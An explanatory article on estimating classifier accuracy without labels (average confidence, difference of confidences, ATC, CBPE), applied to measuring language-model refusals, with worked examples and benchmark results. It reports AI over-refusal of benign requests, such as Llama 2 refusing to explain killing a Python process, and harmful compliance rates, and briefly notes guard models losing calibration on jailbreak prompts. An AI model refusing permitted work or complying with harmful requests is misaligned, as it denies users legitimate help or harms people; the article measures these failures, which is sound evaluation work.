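# Average thresholded confidence and related accuracy estimators, applied to refusals by language models

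## What is being estimated, and why without labels?

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates how often a classifier is right on new data that nobody has labelled. It uses the classifier's own confidence scores, as do two related methods, average confidence and difference of confidences. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced ATC in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) for image and text classifiers, where every input has a correct label. Developers of language models face a similar problem with refusals, where a model declines to do what a user asks.

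Before release, a developer can measure refusals directly. It collects a set of requests, has people decide under its usage policy which ones the model should refuse, runs the model and counts the mistakes. It uses the count to make a safety claim, for example that the model complies with fewer than one in 200 forbidden requests. After release, users send requests that nobody has labelled this way. Reviewers could label a sample, but labelling is slow and expensive, and the traffic keeps changing, so last month's labels may describe requests that few people still send. Unlabelled requests are plentiful and free to collect.

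Test sets often differ from ordinary traffic by design. For the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models had handled badly, because earlier tests had become too easy to show differences between models. It also ran the tests without the product's additional safeguards, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the share of everyday requests that a model gets wrong.

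That share matters when a developer has to justify a release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. If the argument relies partly on a refusal rate, the developer needs reason to believe that the rate measured before release still holds in use.

### Classifiers, confidence and calibration

A classifier takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a number for each label, the logit, and passing the logits through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

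$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$. The classifier predicts the label with the largest softmax value, and that value is its confidence. With three labels and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts the first label with confidence 0.67.

Nothing in the formula makes 0.67 a true probability of being right. A classifier for which it is one has the property of calibration: among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts $n$ labelled predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence,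 and compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take 100 predictions by a ten-label classifier and three bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
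| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. Over all 100 predictions, mean confidence is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.61, so the overconfidence gap is 0.11. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the classifier was underconfident in the lowest bin, which offsets a little of its overconfidence elsewhere. A classifier can therefore have no overconfidence gap and still be badly calibrated.

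Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were mostly overconfident, with an ECE typically between 4 and 10%. Part of their explanation is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, after which further training can still reduce the loss by raising confidence. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number $T$. With $T = 2$, the logits above become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the labels stays the same, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. Developers choose $T$ using labelled data, normally the value that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood. On one image task, the method cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

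This success depends on two conditions. Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled data used to fit $T$ came from the same distribution as the test data. The classifier must also make some errors on the labelled data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that if it makes none, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which sets every confidence to 1. If the labelled set was just too small to contain an error, the procedure makes overconfidence worse. A developer whose model no longer fails its refusal tests would be in this position.

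If a classifier were calibrated on the new data, its mean confidence there would equal its accuracy, so we could estimate its accuracy without labels. The estimators differ in how they handle miscalibration.

### Source data, target data and shift

Source data is the labelled data on which developers assess a model before deployment, and target data is the unlabelled data the model receives in use. Garg and colleagues describe a setting in which the developer has a fixed model, labelled source data that the model was not trained on, and unlabelled target inputs. The task is to estimate the model's accuracy on the target data, not to improve the model.

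If source and target data followed the same distribution, accuracy on the source data would be a fair estimate of accuracy on the target data. Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. The inputs may change while each input keeps its correct label, as when users ask more about medicines and less about software than in the test set. The frequencies of the labels may change while the mix of inputs under each label stays the same, as when the usual kinds of harmful request become ten times more common. Or the correct label for the same wording may change, as when OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes may be under 18.

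### Refusals and their four outcomes

A safety refusal is a refusal on the ground that helping would be harmful or against the developer's policy. Models also decline because they do not know the answer, and the two kinds of refusal look much alike. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a 2024 taxonomy of refusals, makes this its main division and lists a model's training cutoff among the "cannot" reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolated the difference with sets of four near-identical prompts. One template asks how to find someone's phone number. If the person is fictional, the model should say that it cannot know, and if the person is real and their privacy is at stake, it should give a safety refusal. Each of these two prompts has a harmless, answerable counterpart.

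Son and colleagues compared the internal activations of six models on 213 sets of prompts. Safety refusals and knowledge refusals moved the activations in broadly similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 means identical). A simple classifier trained on activations to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. So an internal signal of refusal may well respond to both kinds, and anyone using it to count safety refusals would have to separate them. The sets are cleaner than real traffic, because Son and colleagues kept only those on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

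Confidence matters differently for knowledge refusals and safety refusals. A model should decline a factual question when it is likely to get the answer wrong, so low confidence in the answer is a reason to refuse. Low confidence is not a reason for a safety refusal, since a model may know perfectly well how to do something it should not explain. The standard of correctness also differs. Whether a knowledge refusal was needed depends on the facts, whereas a safety refusal is right or wrong only relative to a policy. The policy label records whether, under a stated policy, a request deserves a refusal or a response is harmful.

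Setting the policy label of a request against what the model did gives four outcomes:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy: refuse (harmful request)** | correct refusal | harmful compliance |
| **Policy: answer (benign request)** | over-refusal | correct answer |

In a common example of over-refusal, Meta's Llama 2 was asked "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. It refused, with a lecture on not harming living beings. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "over-refusal" differently, for declining factual questions that the model would have answered correctly. Below, the term always refers to refusals that come from the model's policy, as in the Python example.

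The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers. The accuracy of its refusal decisions is the share of all requests on which its choice matches the policy label. If a fraction $h$ of requests are harmful, and the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance are $o$ and $c$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-h)(1-o) + h(1-c)$$

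Harmful requests are usually a small minority, so this figure can hide the error that people worry about most. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both error rates for 21 models with openly available weights. On a benchmark of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B over-refused 11.12% of the time and complied harmfully 0.30% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-7B's rates were 0.26% and 29.71%. The paper counts only unsafe answers as harmful compliance, so a safe reply to a harmful request counts as correct here. If 1% of requests are harmful, the formula gives Llama an accuracy of 89.0% and DeepSeek 99.4%, although DeepSeek gives an unsafe answer to nearly three in ten harmful requests. Llama has the higher accuracy only when more than about 27% of requests are harmful. Even an exact estimate of accuracy would not show a safety team how often a model complies harmfully,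 and it would change with the mix of requests.

Neither error rate can be estimated from the other. Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, effectively zero. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on both. The two errors can also change separately between versions of a model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

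### Two obstacles

Methods such as ATC assume a classifier that picks one label from a list and attaches a confidence to it. A language model instead writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its softmax values are probabilities of the next token, and none of them is a confidence that the whole reply is a refusal. Someone has to decide afterwards whether the text was a refusal, and many texts fall in between. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how models decline to answer, treats refusal as a scale from 0 to 1, with intermediate values for replies that combine "I don't know" with a guess.

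Even the end points are open to question. Wen and colleagues do not count ignoring or reframing a question as declining to answer, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas told their automated judges to count an evasive reply as a refusal. Support is growing for dropping the two-way choice altogether. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 paper on how models word their refusals, cites work in favour of safe completions, which meet the user's underlying need without the harmful details. OpenAI already scores its models by whether a response breaks policy, not by whether the model refused.

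The choice of judge matters more for some errors than for others. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models from different families label every response. The two sets of over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but for harmful compliance the correlation was only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The disputes clustered on replies that helped a little, or helped after a disclaimer. One of the two researchers read 50 of the disputed cases and reports agreeing with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. Those numbers cannot both be right if the judges disagreed on every case, so the check does little to show which judge to trust. The true harmful compliance rate that an estimator should match is therefore uncertain by a wide margin.

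A model may also refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, because chat models usually choose their words with some randomness. The chance of a refusal is the model's refusal probability for that prompt. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *When Safety Blocks Sense*, built a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped so that each group repeats one intent in different words, and found models that accept one phrasing and reject a close paraphrase. The measured rate of over-refusal therefore depends partly on how the test prompts are worded.

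Even if all of this were solved, confidence would be informative only as far as it tracks correctness, and that link can break when the data changes. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on new domains. According to Mattei and Loureiro, who draw on work from 2025, language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, both common in today's chat models, put this calibration at risk.

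Evidence closer to refusals comes from guard models, separate classifiers that label a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested several of them on jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The best, WildGuard, still classified these prompts well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 92.8%. But its ECE was 34.9%, compared with an average of 14.4% on seven other sets of prompts. Its classifications held up under the shift much better than its probabilities, which are all that a label-free estimator can use.

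## How do these methods turn confidence into an accuracy estimate?

Each of these methods assigns every target item a credit and reports the average credit as the estimated accuracy. In average confidence (AC), the credit is the item's confidence. Difference of confidences (DoC) first subtracts the same fixed amount from every confidence. ATC assigns 1 to items that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents the methods in this common form.

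One small example can serve for all of them. Suppose a screening classifier sorts requests to a chatbot into two labels, "refuse" and "answer". With only two labels to choose from, its confidence is never below 0.5. The developer has labelled ten source requests, and the classifier decided eight of them correctly. It has also scored ten target requests that nobody has labelled. Sorted from high to low, the confidences are:

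| | | | | | | | | | | | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | .99 | .98 | .97 | .95 | .93 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .70 | .60 | .867 |
| Target | .98 | .96 | .94 | .90 | .85 | .78 | .72 | .70 | .65 | .55 | .803 |

Ten requests are far too few for a usable estimate, but they let a reader check every step by hand.

### Average confidence

AC takes the confidence $c_i$ of each of the $n$ target items and reports the mean:

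$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

In the example it gives 80.3%. This is the right estimate if the classifier is calibrated on the target data.

Calibration also gives the estimate a margin of error. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) treats each prediction as a coin toss with its own chance of success, so the number of correct predictions has a known distribution (the Poisson binomial). For the ten target items, the expected number correct is 8.03 and the standard deviation is 1.18, or about 12 percentage points of accuracy. With 1,000 items and the same spread of confidences, the standard deviation would fall to about 1.2 points. This margin covers only chance variation and assumes the confidences are true probabilities, so a miscalibrated classifier can produce a narrow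 margin around the wrong number.

In the example's source data, mean confidence is 86.7% and accuracy is 80%, so the model is overconfident by 6.7 points. AC does not correct for this gap, but a developer can do so by temperature scaling the confidences before taking the mean. Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that makes the correct labels most likely, whereas Li and colleagues choose the one that makes mean source confidence equal source accuracy. In the example, Li and colleagues' method gives a temperature of about 1.5, and the mean of the rescaled target confidences is 73.7%.

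### Difference of confidences

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that the change in a classifier's average confidence from one dataset to another is informative about its accuracy even when the classifier is overconfident. Write $\bar c_S$ and $\bar c_T$ for mean confidence on source and target data, and $a_S$ for source accuracy. The direct form of DoC is

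$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{DoC}} = a_S - (\bar c_S - \bar c_T)$$

In the example, mean confidence falls by 6.4 points, so the estimate is 80 − 6.4 = 73.6%. Rearranging the formula gives $\bar c_T - (\bar c_S - a_S)$, which is AC minus the overconfidence gap measured on source data. DoC is therefore correct even for a miscalibrated classifier, provided the gap is the same on source and target data. If the gap widens on target data, the estimate is too high by the amount it widens.

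Implementations of DoC should use this accuracy form. Garg and colleagues restate the method as an estimate of error, but their formula gives the confidence change the wrong sign, so the estimated error falls when confidence falls. In the example, that formula would give an accuracy of 86.4%.

Guillory and colleagues adjust the calculation when the target data contain only some of the source labels. Their classifiers chose among the 1,000 labels of the ImageNet photo dataset, but some target sets covered only 200. For these sets, they averaged source confidence only over items with a shared label and took the largest probability among the shared labels. Otherwise, part of the difference in confidence would come from the shorter list of labels.

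The second form of DoC doesn't assume that a point of lost confidence costs exactly one point of accuracy. It estimates the exchange rate from data:

1. Collect or create several labelled datasets that differ from the source data.
2. On each one, record the drop in mean confidence and the true drop in accuracy.
3. Fit a regression $R$ that predicts the second from the first.
4. For a new unlabelled target set, compute the drop in mean confidence, and report $a_S - R(\bar c_S - \bar c_T)$.

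Suppose the developer of the screening classifier had three such sets, on which confidence fell by 3, 6 and 10 points and accuracy fell by 6, 12 and 20. Accuracy then falls two points for each point that confidence falls, so the 6.4-point drop in confidence on the target data implies a 12.8-point drop in accuracy, for an estimated accuracy of 67.2%. The direct form is the special case where accuracy falls one point for each point of confidence.

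Guillory and colleagues created their labelled sets by altering ImageNet photographs with noise, weather effects and digital distortions. They fitted a separate line for each of 12 classifiers, then estimated accuracy on natural shifts such as sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects. The fitted form came closer to the true accuracy than the direct form on these shifts. Its weakness is that it needs labelled sets of shifted data. Garg and colleagues object that the relation between confidence and accuracy can vary a good deal between kinds of shift, so a developer would have to know in advance how the data will change to build suitable sets. For refusals, the developer would have to label several sets of shifted requests, for example in other languages or from other kinds of user, and hope that real traffic shifts in a similar way.

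### Average thresholded confidence

ATC replaces the mean with a count. It needs a score $s_i$ for each item that tends to be high when the classifier is right, and it works in two steps. On the $m$ labelled source items, find the threshold $t$ for which the share of items above it equals the accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \mathbb{1}[s_i > t] = a_S$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Then apply the same threshold to the target items and report the share above it:

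$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{ATC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{target}} \mathbb{1}[s_i > t]$$

Eight of the ten source decisions were right, so the threshold must have eight source confidences above it and two below, such as 0.75. Six of the ten target confidences exceed 0.75, so the estimated target accuracy is 60%.

The threshold is set so that the number of source items above it equals the number the classifier got right, but the eight items above it need not be the eight correct ones. The classifier may have been wrong on an item at 0.97 and right on one at 0.60, and the two cancel. For the estimate to be accurate on target data, the two counts must match there too. Garg and colleagues point out that some threshold always makes them match, but it may differ from the source threshold, and finding it requires target labels. The method therefore relies on the source threshold being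 close enough.

The threshold is also not unique in a small sample. Any value between 0.70 and 0.80 leaves eight source items above it, but on the target data a threshold of 0.71 gives an estimate of 70%, 0.75 gives 60%, and 0.79 gives 50%. With thousands of source items, neighbouring scores are usually so close that the choice hardly matters, but it can still matter where labelled items are scarce.

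Garg and colleagues tried two scores, the maximum confidence used in the example and the negative entropy $\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the softmax value of label $k$. Negative entropy also depends on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability over the other labels. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum confidence, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the second prediction counts as less certain. With two labels, the largest probability determines the other one, so both scores rank every item in the same order and ATC gives the same estimate with either.

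Since only the order of the confidences matters, ATC is unaffected by some kinds of miscalibration. If a classifier's confidences are all too high but correctly ordered, fitting the threshold corrects for the error. For the same reason, temperature scaling has no effect on ATC when there are two labels. With more labels, it can change the order. For example, an item with logits 4, 2 and −6 has a confidence of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 2, while an item with logits 4, 1 and 1 goes from 0.91 to 0.69. Garg and colleagues applied temperature scaling before fitting the threshold. This usually improved their ATC estimates, which were mostly closer to the true accuracy than those of AC or DoC.

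### Why the three estimates differ

For the same ten target requests in the example, AC estimates an accuracy of 80.3%, DoC 73.6% and ATC 60%. DoC's estimate is lower than AC's because DoC subtracts the overconfidence gap of 6.7 points. DoC and ATC differ because they count a loss of confidence differently.

Each target confidence is lower than the source confidence at the same position, by between 0.01 and 0.13, and the drops add up to 0.64. DoC averages the drops over the ten items, so its estimate falls by 6.4 points. For ATC, eight of the ten drops make no difference, because both values lie on the same side of the 0.75 threshold. The other two cross it, at the seventh position (0.85 to 0.72) and the eighth (0.80 to 0.70). Each crossing lowers the ATC estimate by 10 points, for a total of 20.

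ATC can also be less sensitive than DoC. If the five most confident target requests all dropped to 0.76, ATC's estimate would stay at 60% because none would cross the threshold, while DoC's would fall to 65.3%. A small change in confidence can shift ATC's estimate if it crosses the threshold, but changes that don't cross it have no effect. DoC's estimate falls equally for each point of confidence lost, wherever the loss occurs. Without labels, we can't tell from the ten confidences which estimate is closest to the true accuracy.

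### Separating the two kinds of error

Evaluating a refusal classifier also requires separate estimates of over-refusal and harmful compliance, which confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) provides. Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues (2022) described it in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* for a classifier that identifies quasars from measurements of light, and Kivimäki and colleagues later worked out its statistics. The method computes an expected confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of predicted and true label. For the screening classifier, this is the table of four refusal outcomes.

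Let $p_i$ be the calibrated probability that request $i$ deserves a refusal. If the classifier refuses a request with confidence 0.85, then $p_i$ is 0.85, and if it answers with confidence 0.98, then $p_i$ is 0.02. The expected counts are sums of these probabilities:

| | Classifier refuses | Classifier answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Request deserves refusal** | $\sum p_i$ | $\sum p_i$ |
| **Request deserves an answer** | $\sum (1-p_i)$ | $\sum (1-p_i)$ |

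Each sum runs over the requests in its own column. Suppose the classifier refused the four target requests with confidences .85, .78, .72 and .55 and answered the other six. CBPE then gives expected counts of 2.90 correct refusals and 1.10 over-refusals among the refused requests, and 5.13 correct answers and 0.87 harmful compliances among the answered ones. The correct decisions add up to 8.03 out of ten, which is the same as the AC estimate, but CBPE also splits the expected errors into over-refusals and harmful compliances.

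Any rate defined by the four counts can be computed from them. The expected number of harmful requests is 2.90 + 0.87 = 3.77, of which the classifier answers 0.87, so the harmful compliance rate is about 23%. Its margin of error is harder to compute than that of accuracy because both numbers in the ratio are uncertain. Kivimäki and colleagues go through every possible pair of counts and multiply their probabilities, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of predictions. They also give shortcuts for computing a single best estimate.

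CBPE needs calibration as much as AC does, and the raw confidences in the example are too high. The usual procedure is to calibrate them on labelled source data first. Humphrey and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed frequency of the label at that score, adjusted so that the result never decreases as the score rises. They recommend it for sets of about 1,000 examples or more. Calibrating with the temperature of 1.5 found above raises the expected number of harmful compliances from 0.87 to 1.27, and the estimated harmful compliance rate from 23% to 33%.

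A small miscalibration affects the estimated number of harmful compliances much more than it affects estimated accuracy. If the classifier answers 1,000 requests with a confidence of 0.99 each, CBPE estimates ten harmful compliances. If the confidence is 0.999, it estimates one. Estimated accuracy differs by less than a percentage point between the two cases, but the estimated number of harmful compliances differs by a factor of ten. Calibration on source data rarely carries over to new traffic, so confidences there are unlikely to be accurate to the last decimal place. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a successor to CBPE for shifts where the inputs change but their correct labels do not.

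### Class-specific thresholds and offsets

ATC fits one threshold to all the source data, and DoC fits one offset. Li and colleagues argue that this goes wrong when one label is much rarer than the others. A classifier trained on unbalanced data often mistakes rare items for common ones but seldom the reverse, so its predictions of the common label tend to be overconfident and its predictions of the rare label underconfident. A single threshold or offset averages these two errors and mostly reflects the common label.

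Suppose the developer has 1,000 labelled source requests. The classifier answers 980 of them, always with confidence above 0.8, and ten of those answers are harmful compliances. It refuses the other 20, with confidences between 0.6 and 0.8, and is right on 18. It is therefore right on 988 requests in total, so ATC sets the threshold to leave 988 requests above it. Every answer has higher confidence than every refusal, so those 988 are the 980 answers and the eight most confident refusals. ATC counts all the answers as correct and the other 12 refusals as mistakes. Its estimate of overall accuracy, 98.8%, is exactly right, but it estimates zero harmful compliances when there are ten among the 28 harmful requests.

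Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, fits a separate parameter for each predicted label. For ATC, the threshold $t_j$ for label $j$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i = j} \mathbb{1}[s_i > t_j] = a_j$$

where $m_j$ is the number of source items that the classifier gave label $j$, and $a_j$ is the share of those that it got right. In the case above, the threshold for answers would leave out the ten least confident answers, and the threshold for refusals would leave out the two least confident refusals. For DoC, each label gets its own offset $d_j$, the mean confidence of the source items with that predicted label minus their accuracy. MOVAL does the same for temperature scaling, and it can average the calibrated probabilities from several variants.

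The estimates for each label then fill in the confusion matrix. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) do this for chest X-ray classifiers in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They multiply the estimated share of positive predictions that are right by the number of positive predictions to get the expected number of true positives. They count the remaining positive predictions as false positives and treat negative predictions the same way.

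The ten-item example needs a little more detail to show this. Suppose the source refusals were the requests with confidences .85, .80, .70 and .60, and the classifier got three of the four right. It answered the other six and got five right. A threshold of 0.65 for refusals and 0.92 for answers fits these results. The offsets are −1.25 points for refusals, which are slightly underconfident, and 12 points for answers. On the target data, the methods divide the ten requests as follows:

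| Method | Correct refusals | Over-refusals | Correct answers | Harmful compliances | Accuracy | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBPE, raw confidences | 2.90 | 1.10 | 5.13 | 0.87 | 80.3% | 23% |
| CBPE after temperature scaling | 2.64 | 1.36 | 4.73 | 1.27 | 73.7% | 33% |
| DoC, offset for each label | 2.95 | 1.05 | 4.41 | 1.59 | 73.6% | 35% |
| ATC, one threshold | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 60% | 50% |
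| ATC, threshold for each label | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 50% |

The two versions of ATC give the same estimates of accuracy and the harmful compliance rate, but they divide the four errors differently between harmful compliance and over-refusal. ATC counts two as harmful compliance with a single threshold and three with a threshold for each label.

Using separate offsets for refusals and answers leaves the DoC accuracy estimate at 73.6%, because the classifier refuses four requests in ten on both source and target data. The two forms of DoC give different estimates when the mix of predictions changes. Suppose the classifier refused eight of the ten target requests, and the mean confidence within each label stayed the same. Overall mean confidence would drop, because refusals have lower mean confidence than answers. Pooled DoC would treat this drop as a loss of accuracy and estimate 68.4%,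 while DoC with an offset for each label would estimate 73.7%, almost the same as before. Li and colleagues' class-specific versions had lower average errors than the pooled ones in their tests, although separate parameters do not correct for every effect of a change in the mix.

Fitting a separate parameter for each label requires labelled data for every label. In the example of 1,000 requests, the refusal threshold depends on only 20 refusals. The measured share of correct refusals, 90%, has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and this uncertainty carries over directly to the estimate. MOVAL fits a parameter for a label only if the source data contain both items that the classifier gave that label and items that truly have it. For labels with few cases, Li and colleagues suggest sharing one parameter among several labels. This helps a classifier with 100 labels, but with only two labels,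 sharing is the same as using the pooled method.

### What each method needs

All of these methods need a score for every target item, which means access to the classifier's probabilities and not only to its decisions. They don't need access to its internal workings. They differ in what they take from source data and in what has to stay true after the shift:

| Method | Needed from source data | What must hold on target data |
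|---|---|---|
| AC | nothing, or labels to calibrate with | confidences are calibrated on average |
| DoC, direct | accuracy and mean confidence | the overconfidence gap is unchanged |
| DoC, regression | the same, plus several labelled shifted sets | accuracy falls with confidence as it did in those sets |
| ATC | accuracy and all scores | the share above the threshold still equals accuracy |
| CBPE | labels to calibrate with | probabilities are calibrated for refusals and for answers |
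| Class-specific DoC and ATC | accuracy and scores for each predicted label | the DoC or ATC condition holds within each label |

The source data must also exclude the classifier's training examples, because the classifier is nearly perfect on those and a threshold or offset fitted to that accuracy would be wrong.

A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source data also causes problems, particularly for ATC. The threshold then has to lie below every source score, so ATC counts a target item as an error only if the classifier is less confident about it than about any source item. Direct DoC still estimates accuracy as 100% minus the drop in mean confidence, but there are no source errors to show how confidence relates to mistakes. A developer of a well-trained refusal classifier would therefore need a source set large or difficult enough to contain some failures.

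Finally, the classifier has to stay fixed, because the source accuracy, offsets and thresholds describe only the version they were computed on. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that adjust their own parameters to each batch of unlabelled data, so Kim and colleagues run source data through the classifier again after every update. Likewise, a developer who retrains a model or changes its instructions has to run the labelled source requests through the new version before relying on the estimates.

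## How close do the estimates come on ordinary classifiers?

The best of these methods usually estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points when the target data contain familiar things in a different form, such as blurred photographs. Errors often exceed ten points, and sometimes reach thirty, when the target data contain kinds of items that were not in the training data. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers have many labelled sets of shifted images for checking estimates.

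### The ATC testbed

Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on 13 datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on several target sets each. For ImageNet, the target sets include 95 corrupted copies of the test photographs (19 kinds of damage, such as noise and motion blur, each at five strengths), three newly collected sets of photographs and a set of sketches. Other target sets contain satellite images taken in later years than the training images. For Amazon reviews, the classifier predicts the star rating, and the target sets contain reviews by customers who are not in the training data. The image classifiers were mainly DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 networks, and the text classifiers were fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a small language model.

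Garg and colleagues used the target labels only to compute the estimation error, which they averaged over target sets and four training runs. Their comparison includes model disagreement, which needs no confidence scores. This method trains two copies of a network on the same data with different randomness, and estimates the error rate as the share of target items on which the copies give different labels.

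The table shows the average estimation error in percentage points. All classifiers were temperature-scaled on source data, and ATC used negative entropy as its score.

| Target data | ATC | DoC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photographs and sketches | 0.80 | 5.76 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 4.89 | 7.90 | 6.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), corruptions | 3.87 | 11.08 | 6.55 |
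| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 1.59 | 2.28 | 17.87 |
| Entity-30, familiar subgroups | 7.64 | 13.46 | 12.92 |
| Entity-30, unseen subgroups | 10.57 | 25.42 | 23.16 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subgroups | 10.26 | 15.58 | 16.63 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subgroups | 18.26 | 29.31 | 29.56 |

ATC came closest in every row. On the new ImageNet photographs and sketches, its error was about five points lower than DoC's and varied little between training runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.44. But an error of 0.8 points is still larger than the failure rate in a claim that a model complies with fewer than one in 200 forbidden requests, which is below 0.5%.

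DoC did little better than plain average confidence, which had an error of 6.02 in the first row and 11.91 on the CIFAR-10 corruptions. Temperature scaling had already removed most of the overconfidence gap on source data, so DoC had only a small correction to make.

ATC's error also depended on the choice of score. On the ImageNet corruptions, temperature scaling raised the error from 2.61 to 4.89 with negative entropy but lowered it from 3.34 to 2.53 with maximum confidence. A developer without target labels could not have known which version to use.

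Disagreement did fairly well on corrupted images and badly on the Amazon reviews. One weakness is that it counts an item as correct whenever both copies make the same mistake, which makes them look more accurate than they are.

### Unseen subgroups

The last four rows come from BREEDS, a benchmark that merges ImageNet's classes into broader ones. A classifier might learn the class "dog" from golden retrievers and then be tested on huskies. The rows for familiar and unseen subgroups use the same kinds of corruption and newly collected photographs, so the difference between them comes from the change of subgroups. That change raised ATC's error on Entity-30 by about three points and DoC's by about twelve. On Nonliving-26, it nearly doubled both errors.

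Labelled examples of other shifts made DoC considerably more accurate. Garg and colleagues fitted its regression form on the target sets with familiar subgroups, then applied it to the sets with unseen ones. This cut the error from 24.71 to 12.28 on Entity-30 and from 29.91 to 18.13 on Nonliving-26. ATC with maximum confidence, which used no labelled shifted data, had errors of 10.21 and 19.37 on the same datasets. The fitted form of DoC was slightly more accurate than ATC on Nonliving-26 and less accurate on the other three datasets in the benchmark.

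Most of these errors are unsafe because they make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, found that earlier methods often underestimate the error rate, sometimes by a wide margin. On some Nonliving-26 target sets, ATC estimated an error rate of about 10% when nearly all the predictions were wrong. For a refusal classifier, the equivalent of an unseen subgroup would be a type of harmful request missing from the test set, such as a new kind of fraud.

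### DoC's own tests and deliberately hard images

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet classifiers on six natural shifts. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 points. AC reduced the error to 9.2 points, the direct form of DoC to 7.2, and the regression form, fitted on corrupted photographs, to 5.0. Sketches and artistic renditions were the hardest shifts, and even the regression's average error on them was larger than AC's error on the other shifts.

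The regression form improved on AC for every network except one that had been trained heavily on corrupted images. Guillory and colleagues suggest that fitting the regression on corrupted images may make the estimate worse for such a network, because the network has learned to handle them.

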